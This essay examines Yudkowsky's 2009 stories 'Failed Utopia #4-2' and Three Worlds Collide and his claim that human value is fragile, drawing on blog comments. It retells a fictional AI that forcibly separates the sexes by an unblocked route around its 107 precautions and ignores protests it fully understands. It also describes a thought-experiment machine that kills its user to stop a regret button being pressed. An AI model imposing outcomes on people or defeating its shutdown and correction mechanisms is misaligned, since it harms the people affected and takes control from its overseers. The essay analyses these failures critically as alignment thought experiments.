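# Rationalist Fiction About Failed Utopias and Alien Moralities, and the Claim That Human Value Is Fragile

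## The claim that human value is fragile, and why its author turned to fiction

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. In January and February 2009 he published two pieces of fiction on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. "Failed Utopia #4-2" is a short story about an AI that sets out to make everyone happy and splits the human species in two. *Three Worlds Collide* is a novella in which a human spaceship meets two alien species, the Babyeaters and the Super Happy People. The Babyeaters regard eating most of their children as the core of morality. The Super Happy People have abolished their own suffering and want to abolish everyone else's.

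Both stories appeared in the middle of a long series of essays about what people value and what would happen if a powerful AI got it slightly wrong. The essays repeatedly make two claims. Complexity of value is the claim that what humans care about has many parts and that nobody can compress it into one simple principle. Fragility of value is the claim that a future shaped by goals missing even one important part of human value could lose nearly all its worth. The stories partly dramatize the fragility claim, but the short story grew out of a narrower worry about love and sex, and Yudkowsky wrote the novella mainly to illustrate a theory of what moral words mean.

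### The argument for fragility

In *Value is Fragile*, an essay of 29 January 2009, Yudkowsky argues that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that carry over human "morals and metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals. He estimates that the claim rests on about three quarters of everything he had posted on the blog, and tells readers he will assume those earlier arguments and give only the conclusion.

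The argument begins with what intelligence is. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), the long essay that sets out his view of morality, Yudkowsky describes a simple planning machine for saving children. The machine works forward from the actions open to it and marks every situation it could reach. It also works backward from situations in which the child lives and marks whatever leads to them. Where the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan, which it carries out. The search does not depend on the goal being a child's life. If the goal were paperclips, the same procedure would produce plans for making paperclips, and a more intelligent machine would produce better ones.

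Yudkowsky lists some of readers' common objections to this claim. One is that a superintelligence would notice that its utility function (the rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them) was wrong, and rewrite it. But it would need some standard by which to judge the function wrong, and the function is the standard it has. A more serious objection is that boredom must have evolved because it is useful, so minds without it should lose out. Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing between wanting a thing as a means and wanting it for itself. Any capable agent will explore as a means, trying some options before it settles. Once further searching is no longer likely to be worth the effort, such an agent stops and repeats the best thing it has found. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky attributes to an accident of natural selection. The LessWrong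 summary of *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay from ten days earlier, makes the same point about sympathy. An AI might well predict what others feel, but there is no reason to expect an arbitrary AI to share the feeling.

This shows that a mind can be intelligent without having human-style boredom or sympathy. It shows less about how often intelligent minds would have these traits in practice, since that depends on which minds people build and how.

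The next step in the argument is that the human goal has many parts. For the child-saving machine, "should" stands for a single property, whether an action leads to the child living. Yudkowsky says in *The Meaning of Right* that for a person it stands for an enormous bundle of questions, such as whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and whether anyone served justice. The bundle also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind. Nobody can write it out, because it is too large and because people use it without being able to see it. No single item can serve as the only test, either. Yudkowsky would pull a child off the railway tracks, but not if doing so left everyone on Earth unable to love.

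He later gave this a more technical form in *Complexity of value*, a reference page he last edited in 2016. There he considers an AI that cannot learn from people after its builders finish it. He argues that its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data, and that an AI built to pursue something simple directly would not act acceptably. The restriction matters because an AI that can keep consulting people does not need all of that data in advance.

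Then comes the step that gives *Value is Fragile* its title. Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost everything right:

- One has nearly the whole of human value but lacks boredom. It finds a single superb experience and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach.
- Another knows which feelings people most enjoy but not that those feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, or helped a friend, and has done neither.
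- A third cares about real discoveries and everything else except conscious experience. It goes on discovering things, with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

In near misses like these, the goals match human values in most respects but fail in one or a few. He claims that there is more than one value whose single omission would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

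He gives no numbers, but some invented ones show how a small omission could do so much damage. Suppose a life has a thousand moments, the best possible experience is worth 10, and 999 other experiences are worth 9 each. A mind without boredom would choose the best experience a thousand times, for a total of 10,000, over a varied life worth 9,001. By a human standard on which repeats are worth nothing, the varied life still scores 9,001, but the repetitive one scores only 10, about a tenth of one percent as much. In pursuing a gain of about 11 percent on its own scale, the mind loses nearly all the value on the human one. The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumption about repeats, however. If each repeat kept half its value, the repetitive life would score 5,005, more than half as much as the varied one.

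That is also the clearest way to distinguish complexity from fragility. Complexity is about how long a correct description of human value would have to be, and fragility is about how much would be lost if the description were slightly wrong. Neither implies the other. Value could have hundreds of parts that each add a little, so that losing one would make almost no difference. A four-digit PIN is simple, but it fails if one digit is wrong. Yudkowsky needs both claims, and in this essay he supports fragility almost entirely with the examples above.

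### The cosmopolitan reply

In most of the essay, Yudkowsky answers an opponent who finds this view parochial and asks why the galaxy shouldn't fill up with beings nothing like us who find great value in their own pursuits. Yudkowsky says he would be delighted if it did. If things go right, he expects a civilization of strange people trading unimaginable goods and living lives he could never understand. But if nobody passes human values on, he expects something dull, and his stock example is a universe "tiled with paperclips" by a machine whose only goal is to make them.

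Yudkowsky argues that the opponent's open-mindedness is itself a human value. A paperclip maximizer has no wish for variety or for minds unlike its own, and not all humans have one either. When open-minded people try to set aside their provincial preferences, they drop the ones that look human but unknowingly keep others, wanting somebody to be conscious, experiences to vary, and people to learn and choose. So when they picture a future without human values, they picture colourful aliens. Yudkowsky doubts that they would even imagine a case bad enough to make them object.

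This seems to give fiction a use, since a story can show readers the bad case when they would never have thought of it themselves. Yudkowsky does not draw that conclusion in the essay, but he started publishing a novella about aliens the next day.

### What each story was for

He was posting almost daily that month. He published *Interpersonal Entanglement* on 20 January and "Failed Utopia #4-2" on 21 January. On 25 January he published an overview of Fun Theory, his 2008–2009 essays on what would make a very good future worth living in. *Value is Fragile* followed on 29 January. The first part of the novella appeared on 30 January, and the other seven parts appeared daily until 6 February. The short story was therefore published eight days before the essay it supposedly dramatizes.

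It is most closely related to the essay published the day before. *Interpersonal Entanglement* starts from a joke in an online chat room that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky uses the word for made-to-measure romantic partners who have no consciousness, and he takes the proposal seriously. He argues that romance is about the most complicated thing people do, because it tangles them up with another mind that has its own wishes, and that redirecting the pleasure to a partner with no inner life would make human existence simpler. He says he grows protective when he considers how easily human existence could collapse "if just a single major value were eliminated", which is an early form of the fragility claim.

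Yudkowsky adds that evolution has not shaped men and women to make each other happy, so each sex might retreat to custom-made partners. He pictures men taking one side of the galaxy and women the other. He calls this "kind of sad" but concedes that he cannot quite argue that his wish for the species to stay together should bind anyone who does not share it.

"Failed Utopia #4-2" depicts that separation with planets instead of the two sides of the galaxy. The made-to-measure woman in the story insists that she is conscious and has feelings, so the essay's main objection, that the romantic partner would not be conscious, no longer applies. The remaining objections are the loss of particular people and the AI's imposition of the arrangement on everyone. The story illustrates a near miss, but it fits poorly with the stronger claim that a near miss leaves nothing of value, because its characters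 end up healthy, unaging and with someone to love.

On the contents page of the novella *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky says that he wrote it "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics" and other questions of rational conduct. He does not mention fragility there, and his aliens are not the kind the fragility essay warns about. Both species are conscious and have moralities they care about, which makes them much closer to the cosmopolitan's colourful galaxy than to the paperclips.

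### What "right" means when aliens use the word

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes a moral claim true. A naturalistic theory explains both without assuming anything beyond the world that science describes. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky proposes a naturalistic theory in which "right" refers to whatever that enormous bundle of human questions picks out.

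He explains it with arithmetic. He imagines people whose brains automatically label any group of objects with the remainder left after dividing by five, so that seventeen apples look "two-ish" to them. A physicist would never find a 2 attached to the apples, yet it is true that the remainder is 2 and false that it is 3. On his account, rightness is similar, because a mind has to calculate it but does not decide what the answer is.

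Yudkowsky uses "right" to refer to one fixed set of questions (did anyone die, are people happy, are they free?), not to whatever a person happens to want. In a second example, someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. He says this would not make killing right, because the pill doesn't change the answers to those questions. It only means that something other than morality now controls what you do.

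A creature with different values may be answering a different question, not making a mistake about what is right. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, posted three days after the novella ended, Yudkowsky marks the difference with an asterisk. If humans felt nothing at the sight of another's pain, he writes, they would ask "What should* we do?", and might conclude that keeping slaves was perfectly all right*. The starred words would guide their actions much as the plain ones guide ours, but would refer to different things. A human and a Babyeater arguing about whether eating children is good are in a similar position. A translator may give both of them the word "good", but they are not disagreeing about one shared fact, and neither has to be reasoning badly.

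Yudkowsky accepts that there are too many possible kinds of mind for any moral argument to persuade them all, and that a paperclip maximizer would not be moved by one. He is more hopeful about people. If three people find a pie, each will think of dividing it into equal thirds, and when people disagree about values, they may often be disagreeing about what they would all conclude with more facts and more time. There is much less reason for that hope with aliens. That leaves bargaining, deceit or force, which supply the novella's plot.

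This theory only partly supports the fragility claim. It sets the standard for judging a future. When Yudkowsky says that a future would contain almost nothing of worth, he means worth by the standard of human values, and he thinks there is no other standard he ought to use. But the theory does not determine how much worth a given future would have by that standard. Minds with other aims might still produce a good deal that humans would value, as a by-product or because their aims overlapped with ours. Someone could therefore accept the whole metaethics and think that value is fairly robust.

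### Why good futures are hard to write

Yudkowsky could have tried to illustrate his essays with a story about a future that goes well, but in two posts from earlier that January he explained why such stories are so difficult to write. *Serious Stories* begins with the observation, which he shares with George Orwell, that nobody would want to live in any of the utopias writers have constructed. Part of the trouble is technical, because stories depend on pain. Manuals for writers advise making every scene end in disaster, whereas real people can go for years without a disaster and be no worse off. In his words, "The best story and the best life will be produced by different criteria". He also suspects that happiness does not come across strongly enough in print, since for humans as they are now it is far easier to produce intense pain than equally intense pleasure.

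He then asks whether pain should exist. The philosopher David Pearce proposes to abolish suffering by re-engineering the nervous system, and Yudkowsky thinks this is very probably feasible. He leans towards an alternative he calls "the path of courage", which would remove the kind of pain that grinds people down and make people stronger, but leave broken hearts and broken legs in the world. One of his reasons comes close to the fragility claim. He does not know how many large pieces of human nature one can delete before the rest collapses into something like a pleasure maximizer. But he also wonders whether he is merely afraid of a big change, and the post ends with "I don't know". Three weeks later, he published a story in which the Super Happy People make Pearce's case to a human crew.

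In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that utopias are also dull because their authors want to reassure. If Benjamin Franklin came to the twenty-first century, he would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. A future that is really better than the present should affect us the same way. Yudkowsky tried to invent such a place by adding any arguably good idea that offended him, including a ban on discussing science in public so that everyone could have the pleasure of discovery. He found the result more attractive than any of his sober proposals, but at that point had published only glimpses of it. He added that most shocking changes are simply bad.

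A story about a future that goes wrong avoids this problem because it already contains a disaster. That may be part of why the published stories are about a failed utopia and a threatened one, though Yudkowsky gave a different reason for using fiction. He held that nonfiction communicates knowledge while fiction communicates experience, and he said he had worked hard to set out the explicit arguments before he dared to publish the novella *Three Worlds Collide*. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* he also conceded that a story can bypass a reader's critical faculties, and that it has to be specific about the future where an honest forecast would be uncertain. He was therefore ambivalent about long fiction and more comfortable with stories that made a short philosophical point, though he said the novella had grown into something longer.

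## Failed Utopia #4-2: an AI told only to make people happy

Yudkowsky wrote "Failed Utopia #4-2" in a single night. It is a few pages long, and nearly all of it is a conversation in a windowless stone cell.

A man named Stephen Grass wakes up there and notices that he falls more slowly than he should. His scars have faded and a fingertip he lost long ago in a knife accident has grown back, but his wedding ring is gone. A weeping woman, more beautiful than anyone he has ever met, is with him and begs him to believe that she had nothing to do with it. When he tells her that he is happily married, she answers that he no longer is.

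A withered figure then appears and explains the situation as a fairy tale. A man who was almost wise found a genie while it was still an infant and decided to raise it himself. The genie was an AI, now the figure in the cell. Its maker gave it one wish, for people to be happy, because he thought this contained all the others. He told it stories of people who had found happiness, and it learned that hard work does people more good than unearned wealth and that love outlasts the pleasure of owning things. It also asked, innocently, about drugs, pleasant lies and lives arranged from outside. So he made sure it would never want to lie, arrange people's lives or, above all, tamper with anyone's mind or personality. He gave it 107 precautions and thought he was being very careful. Then, sooner than he expected, the AI grew to full power in about three hours.

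The AI has stopped Stephen from ageing, enabled his body to repair any injury, and put guards in the air to prevent lethal violence. He can also thrive on cake and cookies. His new home has a mild climate and plenty of food but no industry, so he and his neighbours will have to rebuild science and technology.

The AI leaves the most important change until last. It has concluded that men and women can make each other somewhat happy, but not as happy as possible, even when they truly love each other. It believes that what each sex wants differs too much from what the other is like, and that it could close the gap only by altering their minds. So it has sent all the men to one place and all the women to another, very far away, and has created ideal partners for both. It calls the men's partners verthandi. The weeping woman is Stephen's, and she is five minutes old. The AI will not tell him about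 the women's partners. It expects the divided species to be considerably happier, starting in about a week.

Stephen's wife, Helen, and his daughter, Lisa, are healthy and will live long, happy lives. But he will need decades to develop a way of reaching them, and the AI tells him that Helen will not stay faithful that long. He asks it to die. It replies that about 89.8 percent of humanity has already asked the same, and that one of the precautions will end it when the figure reaches 90 percent. Then it vanishes, but its changes remain. Stephen walks out into the night and vomits on the new grass of Mars.

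### The remedy the AI could not use

The AI's complaint about men and women is Yudkowsky's own, from his essay *Interpersonal Entanglement*. One of his examples was that men and women, as groups, differ in how often they want sex. Instead of separating the sexes, he proposed "a few psychological nudges" to what both do or want, which he bet could remove 90 percent of the needless frustration for large parts of the population. People would still have the interest of loving somebody who was not tailored to them. In the comments, he imagined the two sexes bargaining over the changes. Men would become better at reading women's minds, and in return most of the adjustment in sex drive would come from raising women's rather than lowering men's.

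The AI's maker has ruled out this remedy by forbidding it to tamper with minds. He put that ban above his other precautions, and many careful people would do the same. But the AI still aims to make people as happy as possible, and since it may not change men and women to suit each other a little better, it puts them on different planets. The ban prevents worse outcomes, such as an AI that rewires everyone to be content, but it also rules out the mildest solution to the problem the AI has found.

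### Why understanding does not stop it

Stephen protests that he doesn't want any of this. The AI replies that it understands. It can already predict every argument he will make, and it knows how people would have wanted it programmed if they had foreseen the results, but it "was not programmed to care."

The AI can understand Stephen's protest and still carry out its plan, because its picture of the world is separate from the rule it uses to score outcomes. It learns from the protest that he will be miserable for about a week, and it counts that week against the plan. But the rule adds up happiness, so his refusal counts only as a short period of unhappiness.

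*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a later post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the same explanation for a cruder example, in which an AI told to make humans happy puts them all on a dopamine drip. According to the post, Yudkowsky's view is that such an AI would understand the protests and accept that its own conclusions could be wrong. It would know that its programmers now saw the goal as a mistake, but nobody would have made it want what they had intended.

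The order of events in the fairy tale also matters. The maker chose the goal when the AI was an infant that could not have known everything he meant by it. By the time the AI was clever enough to understand his real intentions, it already had a goal, and learning them did not change it. In comments on the story, several readers argued that a machine able to follow English would be unlikely to misread a wish so badly. That objection fails because Stephen's AI didn't misread anything. A critic of the wider argument later raised the better objection that it assumes somebody writes the goal by hand, which nobody does with a large language model. The story doesn't answer this objection because it takes the fixed goal for granted.

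The AI tells Stephen, "I am evil," and says it does not struggle against its chains because it has no desire to be otherwise. This fits Yudkowsky's theory that "right" refers to a fixed set of human questions. The AI can work out the answers as well as anyone, but they don't motivate it.

The maker had considered objections like Stephen's and deliberately left them off the list. People are often wrong about what will make them happy, and an AI that gave way to every refusal could never give anyone a benefit they would appreciate only later. The AI admits that Stephen is not mistaken "in any real sense". He can see that the plan violates something he values, but the list doesn't distinguish a sound refusal from a confused one.

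### What a 108th precaution would do

A small invented example shows how the AI arrives at its choice. Suppose it can create only three worlds.

| World | What the AI does | Happiness | Do the precautions allow it? | Do people accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ends aging and violence, and keeps marriages | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Wireheads everyone, producing pleasure by direct stimulation of the brain | 100 | No | No |
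| C | Separates the sexes and gives everyone a made-to-measure partner | 90 | Yes | Nearly everyone refuses |

The AI rules out World B because the precautions forbid it. It then chooses World C, which has the highest remaining score, 90, without considering the last column.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the general problem and also uses producing happiness as its example. If designers penalize an AI's top-ranked option, it may next choose the most similar option that escapes the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the AI probably chose the banned behaviour because it scored highly, and very similar behaviours tend to score highly too. World C does resemble World B. Wireheading gives people pleasure without its normal causes, and World C gives Stephen the pleasures of a marriage without his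 wife.

One reader thought it unrealistic that a list of 107 precautions would not include one against breaking up marriages. Adding it as the 108th would rule out World C. If these three worlds were the only options, the AI would then choose A, and Stephen would wake up next to Helen. But an AI that can make Mars habitable in an afternoon has far more than three options. It might leave every couple together and settle a verthandi next door to each husband, for a score of 88. The maker would need a 109th precaution to prevent that. To be safe, he would have to think of and forbid every unacceptable world that scores above 80 before the AI grows up. Readers started proposing extra precautions. Another reader quoted a joke from the cartoon *Futurama* in which an iceberg pierces all 7,000 hulls of a ship and somebody asks when humanity will learn to build one with 7,001.

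A precaution against doing anything that most people would refuse would work much better. It would exclude both World C and the verthandi next door without the maker having to imagine either. Its most obvious gap is that it doesn't settle when the AI should ask. Nearly everyone refuses World C on the first day, but if the AI's forecast is right, they might accept it a month later. The AI could also lead people there in small steps. One reader defended that sort of path, arguing that someone who would never agree to jump from A to B might be content with every step in between, because their desires would change along the way.

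The AI can change those desires without lying or touching anyone's brain, since it can choose the company people keep. Another reader thought this was what had gone wrong in the story, because the AI rewrites what people want wholesale through their companions.

A reader suggested that the maker could instead have wished for a future in which "I do not regret making this wish". Others answered that a genie could grant this by removing the wisher's capacity for regret, or by killing the wisher. The reader explained that the judge should be the wisher's present self, fully informed about the future. A later commenter objected that no human could take in so much information. Someone would first have to enlarge the wisher's mind, and it would then be unclear whose verdict the AI was following.

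### Why the AI let people end it

In February 2013, when LessWrong was rerunning Yudkowsky's essays, a reader asked how an AI that could predict every argument had failed to predict its own shutdown. The AI could have avoided the 90 percent threshold by doing nothing.

The answer depends on whether the precaution is part of the AI's score. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until it gets a future that scores well. It has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses the button gets a terrible score. Because this safeguard is part of the score, the machine prevents the user from pressing the button. In the essay, it drops a flaming beam on the user, who has barely begun to reach for it.

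The shutdown threshold in "Failed Utopia #4-2" seems to be separate from the AI's score. One person who replied in 2013 interpreted it as just an instruction to shut down if a certain thing happens. An AI with such an instruction can foresee the shutdown and have no reason to prevent it, except for any effect on people's happiness. Here that effect is small because the AI's changes outlast it. In the example above, World C still scores 90 without the AI, while World A scores 80 with it.

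The AI tells Stephen to be glad that it did not last longer, which suggests that it would have gone on to raise happiness by means he would have liked even less. If so, the AI does lose something by shutting down, and it might have done better to make its changes gradually so that fewer people objected. A different reader had proposed that the maker gave the AI an enormous reward for dying when people asked it to, so it did the most infuriating thing the precautions allowed. This explains everything in the story, but it requires a much stupider maker. As another reader pointed out, any sane programmer would attach an even larger penalty to making so many people want the AI dead.

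The precaution comes too late in any form. People can't ask the AI to die for splitting up humanity until they know it has done so, and by then they are already on Mars. Some readers suggested a threshold of 70 or 50 percent, which would have removed the AI a little sooner but left much the same world behind. A more useful suggestion was that the AI should undo its changes before shutting down, though a complete reset would also have made Stephen old again. One reader would have found the story more disturbing if the share of people who wanted the AI dead had never reached 90 percent and had fallen as people grew comfortable. This was a real possibility if the AI was right that people would start to feel happier after about a week.

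### Better than what?

The story has drawn more than 250 comments, and many of the early readers liked the world it describes. One called it an epic improvement on the present and on almost every utopia they had read. Another asked what was so bad about a few decades apart. Hanson suggested that Yudkowsky had forgotten to mention that two weeks later Stephen and all other humans were deliriously happy. He granted that Stephen did not now want to be happy if it required this change, but asked what he would think a year or a decade later.

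Yudkowsky had expected disagreement but was a bit shocked that readers defended the world in the story. He suspected they were being contrary and thought some would have attacked the same world if the story had been titled "Successful Utopia #4-2". He wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it, and whether as many women would be content with a matching story about Helen.

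Contrariness can't be the whole explanation, because he soon said he would probably press a button that instantly swapped the present for the world of the story. His reasons were that people are dying now and that the swap would give humanity longer to build a better AI. He and his readers therefore agreed on which of the two worlds to choose, but disagreed about whether that was the right comparison.

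Suppose the present is worth 10, the world of the story 50, and the best world that a well-made AI could have produced 100. The world of the story is then a gain of 40 over the present but a loss of 50 compared with what was possible, so two people could agree on all three numbers and still argue about whether the utopia had failed. If the best possible world is instead worth 10,000, the world of the story is still five times as good as the present, but it has only half a percent of the value that was available. So readers who would gladly move to Mars are not contradicting the claim that value is fragile.

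Several readers saw that the problem was the baseline people used to judge the story's world. One pointed out that people were comparing it with life today, including life in the poorest parts of Africa, and with the universe of paperclips that Yudkowsky had taught them to expect. Another observed that they were counting perfect partners, immortality and an extra planet as gains, but weren't counting the distance from a truly good future as a loss. Someone proposed the word "mehtopia" for a future that is much better than the present but much worse than it could be. Yudkowsky thought it was a good name for this kind of world, but the person who proposed it doubted that the story qualified, because people on Mars could still abuse one another without killing.

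Yudkowsky's reason for pressing the button also depends on the AI being gone. Without it, the unaging people on Mars can try again. If the AI had stayed, it would have kept humanity at the highest score its precautions allowed, perhaps forever, and the better future that had been possible would have been permanently lost.

The story never shows the best possible world. A later commenter argued that it therefore has to work as an intuition pump, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a thought experiment designed to draw out a particular intuition. It has to make the reader feel that some undescribed third possibility is so much better than both the present and the AI's world that ending up with either is a tragedy. The story did not move the commenter, who said this might be because they were in a same-sex relationship.

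That goes a little too far, because readers can assemble one better world from what the story contains. In World A, the AI ends aging and violence but leaves the marriages alone. Stephen would surely prefer that, and so would most of the people asking for the AI's death. But World A only shows that the AI could have done better. It gives no reason to think the best possible world is worth 10,000 rather than 100, and the fragility claim requires a value closer to 10,000.

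Hanson's question was about whether Stephen's verdict now or his verdict in ten years should count. One reader supposed that the later Stephen would think like a wirehead. Asked whether that would be bad, someone answered that it would be bad not for the wirehead but for the mind that had died to create him. Another reader was most horrified that men and women would not choose to reunite. This reader argued that nobody can sulk for twenty years in surroundings that a superintelligence has designed to change what they want, and announced a donation of twenty dollars to Yudkowsky's institute. In a cooler reply about four years later, written as if by the same person looking back, someone conceded that the change did not benefit everyone by their own standards, but called it "a hell of a Kaldor-Hicks improvement", an economist's term for a change whose winners gain enough that they could, in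 principle, compensate the losers.

### Separating the losses

The AI separates Stephen from his wife without giving him a say and provides a partner made to order. One commenter proposed two variants to find out which part of this readers were objecting to. In one, the AI calculates that everyone would be happier with a different human partner, so it breaks up every couple and moves the former partners too far apart to reunite. In the other, it breaks up the couples and wireheads everyone, having calculated that the pleasure outweighs the loss.

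One commenter thought that custom-made partners were rather like wireheading, because people might refuse them beforehand even though they would be happy with them afterward. Another reader replied that this made the term too broad to be useful, since it would also cover growing up. Children who find the opposite sex disgusting also refuse something they will later be glad of.

Both variants still involve force and broken couples. A commenter had already proposed a scenario without either in 2009. The commenter accused Yudkowsky of cheating, arguing that getting trapped would make almost anything a dystopia, and asked readers to imagine made-to-measure partners for both sexes arriving on an otherwise unchanged Earth. The commenter saw only benefits in that scenario. *Interpersonal Entanglement* adds a further case, in which the separation is voluntary.

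| Version | Do existing couples part? | Are the new partners made to order? | Does the AI use force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Failed Utopia #4-2" | Yes | Yes, and conscious | Yes |
| Better-matched human partners | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wireheading instead of partners | Yes | There are none | Yes |
| New partners on an unchanged Earth | Only if they choose to | Yes, and conscious | No |
| *Interpersonal Entanglement* | Yes, by choice | Yes, without consciousness | No |

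The sexes end up apart in both the first and last rows. By Yudkowsky's standards, the unconscious partners in the essay are worse, yet he called the essay's version only "kind of sad", whereas the story ends with a man vomiting. Much of the story's force therefore seems to come from the coercion. That may not be the only difference, because couples who drift apart by choice may have stopped loving each other first. But the comparison suggests that the AI chiefly lacks any concern for whether people control their own lives, which is one of the questions Yudkowsky includes under "right".

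The verthandi also deserves readers' sympathy. The essay set aside the creation of conscious partners because it raised a separate class of objections, and those objections apply to the story. Yudkowsky asked readers to consider how they would like to begin life with no name and generic memories, in a cell with a man who was horrified to see them. In 2013, one reader disliked the idea of creating a conscious being for any purpose, because they felt it limited her power to determine her own life. Yudkowsky had imagined verthandi with different personalities, some of whom moved on after men rejected them, but he left that out of the story.

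### The people missing from the story

The sharpest criticism in the 2013 rerun was about gender. One reader said the story seemed to assume that there are exactly two genders, that everyone is heterosexual, and that men and women have no use for each other except romance. This reader had decided, because of the story and other passages about gender, not to recommend Yudkowsky's essays without large disclaimers. A gay man replied that the story follows one apparently heterosexual man for a few minutes, and asked how the whereabouts of gay men could be relevant to the plot. The critic answered that a five-year-old would have asked, "but what about my friends who are girls". Another reader said the AI is supposed to be wrong, and that mentioning anyone besides Helen would have diluted Stephen's grief.

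This defence works better for the AI than for Stephen, who is supposed to see what is wrong with the plan. He has just lost a daughter as well as a wife. The AI mentions Lisa by name, but Stephen never speaks of her, and his last word in the story is "Helen".

Readers had raised the same point in 2009. One listed siblings, children, parents and friends of the opposite sex, and could not see why a few decades on another planet would stop anyone missing their father. Another said that splitting science fiction fandom in two would seriously damage something that made them happy. These losses count even on the AI's scale, since friends and parents make people happy. Either the AI has included them and World C still scores higher, or it has made a mistake. One reader argued that anyone who trusts the AI's forecast is rejecting a world that would make them happier, while anyone who distrusts it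 has to conclude that the AI is stupid. Yudkowsky's point depends on the forecast being right, because an AI that was merely bad at making people happy would need better information rather than a better goal.

An early commenter guessed that gay people and those who are neither men nor women might be on a moon somewhere. Another reader reasoned that if the AI has to keep people away from partners who suit them less well, it can't let gay people live together either, and each of them would need a separate planet. Yudkowsky is more careful in *Interpersonal Entanglement*. He calls the mismatch between men and women a statistical problem, allows for lucky couples, and reports after a quick search that gay and lesbian couples seem happier with their relationships on average. The AI turns these averages into a rule for everyone, which is odd because it can design a partner for each individual.

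The figure of 89.8 percent is hard to explain because of children. Roughly a quarter of humanity in 2009 was under fifteen, so even if every adult had asked the AI to die, more than half of the children must have asked too. A reader in 2013 concluded that something worse must have happened out of sight, perhaps that the AI had abandoned the children on Earth or killed them, because otherwise so many people would not wish for the death of the only thing that could reverse their situation. Someone replied that children taken from their families might be upset enough to ask. In 2009 a reader had been puzzled by the adults as well, guessing that the AI had broken up good relationships for perhaps 10 percent of people. The reply was that nearly everyone has relatives or close friends of the other sex, or sympathizes with somebody who does. The figure is much easier to believe if most of the people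 who asked were missing a relative or friend.

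## The Babyeaters: a moral species that eats its children

Unlike the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2", which calls itself evil, the Babyeaters in *Three Worlds Collide* consider themselves good, and in many ways the humans who meet them have to agree. The Babyeaters deal honestly with strangers, love their children and have lived at peace for centuries, but they also eat nearly all of their children alive.

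The novella takes place in a future that Yudkowsky labels impossible on its first page. AI and molecular nanotechnology never worked and biotechnology only partly did, yet people can travel faster than light and have settled other planets. There is no superintelligence, so the characters must make the decisions themselves. A research ship, the *Impossible Possible World*, investigates the remains of a nova and finds an alien ship there for the same reason. The aliens transmit a huge archive of their texts and recordings, which an old program translates roughly. The crew then argue around a conference table. They include Akon, who is in command; a psychologist who has just become humanity's first Xenopsychologist; and the Ship's Confessor, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity but not their morals.

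### How "good" came to mean eating children

The recordings show tall crystalline adults chasing small figures like snowflakes and swallowing them. A parent may have a hundred children, of whom one survives. The children have full-sized brains, can talk, and protest as the adults eat them, so "preteens" would be a more accurate translation than "babies". The brain is hard crystal that resists digestion, and the ship's engineer estimates that a child takes about a month to die, probably in great pain.

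The Xenopsychologist reconstructs how this began. The aliens' ancestors had hundreds of offspring at a time, as fish do. When they were about as clever as chimpanzees, they took up a kind of farming, formed tribes to defend their land, and put all the tribe's young in a common pen to feed them. There was never enough food. No parent gained by having fewer children, because the more it put in the pen, the more of the survivors were likely to be its own. But the tribe raised more children in total if the adults culled some of the young and gave the rest more food and attention. Tribes therefore began to enforce the culling. They treated a parent who hid a child, or was merely lenient with its own, as human tribes treat traitors.

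As Babyeater societies grew, the emotions that had evolved to enforce this rule also became the basis for honour, friendship and loyalty. Their word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and they write "wrong" and "mercy" with the same symbol. Once they had the technology, they could have changed themselves to have one child at a time, but they didn't want to. They believe that a parent's ability to overcome its love for its children is the central truth of life.

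Their history is also both admirable and appalling. In every early war, one side exterminated the other. Then the scientific method gave them the idea of a reasonable mistake, which a group might make because it had too little data and not because its members were inherently bad. They no longer needed to kill everyone who was wrong. The users of science killed everybody else in one last war, and world peace followed. In most of their science fiction, the aliens also eat their own children, and in some stories wise elders explain that no species could become intelligent any other way.

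The Babyeaters leave their ship undefended in front of the humans, and they don't fire even after they have learned enough to work out that humans spare their children. Akon therefore refuses to fire first. The Lord Pilot wants to destroy the ship and return with an army to rescue the Babyeater children, but he has no answer when a colleague asks what will happen when those children grow up.

### Why neither side can argue the other round

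The aliens' next message is a treatise, partly in verse, urging humans to eat their children. They say their case rests on universal principles, not on instincts that might vary from star to star. One argument is that having many children and keeping only a few puts a species under stronger selection, so it evolves faster and survives longer. They think this should persuade anyone, since survival matters to everyone. They also quote human authorities on sacrifice and loyalty, old environmentalist writing on population control, and Adolf Hitler, not having realised what humans think of him.

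The crew soon notice that the Babyeaters could speed up their evolution by having thousands of children each instead of hundreds, but have never tried. One officer points out that human sperm and eggs already undergo strong selection, and wonders whether the aliens might accept something similar as a substitute. The Xenopsychologist replies that the Babyeaters were eating babies millions of years before they knew what evolution was. Refuting the evolutionary argument would not change what they do, because they never did it for that reason. A reader of the first chapter likewise said that the Babyeaters came to value eating children because it was good for the tribe, but now value it for itself.

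Akon has been composing a message to the Babyeaters, and he sees that it would fail in the same way. A human would probably argue that the children suffer and want to live. The Babyeaters already know that, which is why they regard the killing as a sacrifice. In Yudkowsky's metaethics, the two species' words for "good" refer to different questions, so an answer to one isn't an answer to the other. The Xenopsychologist says that even creatures so skilled at rationalizing could not conclude that eating babies was "not a babyeating thing". She also thinks persuading them would be a disaster. The Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness, so if they came to believe they had committed a wrong on this scale, they would hunt themselves down to the last one.

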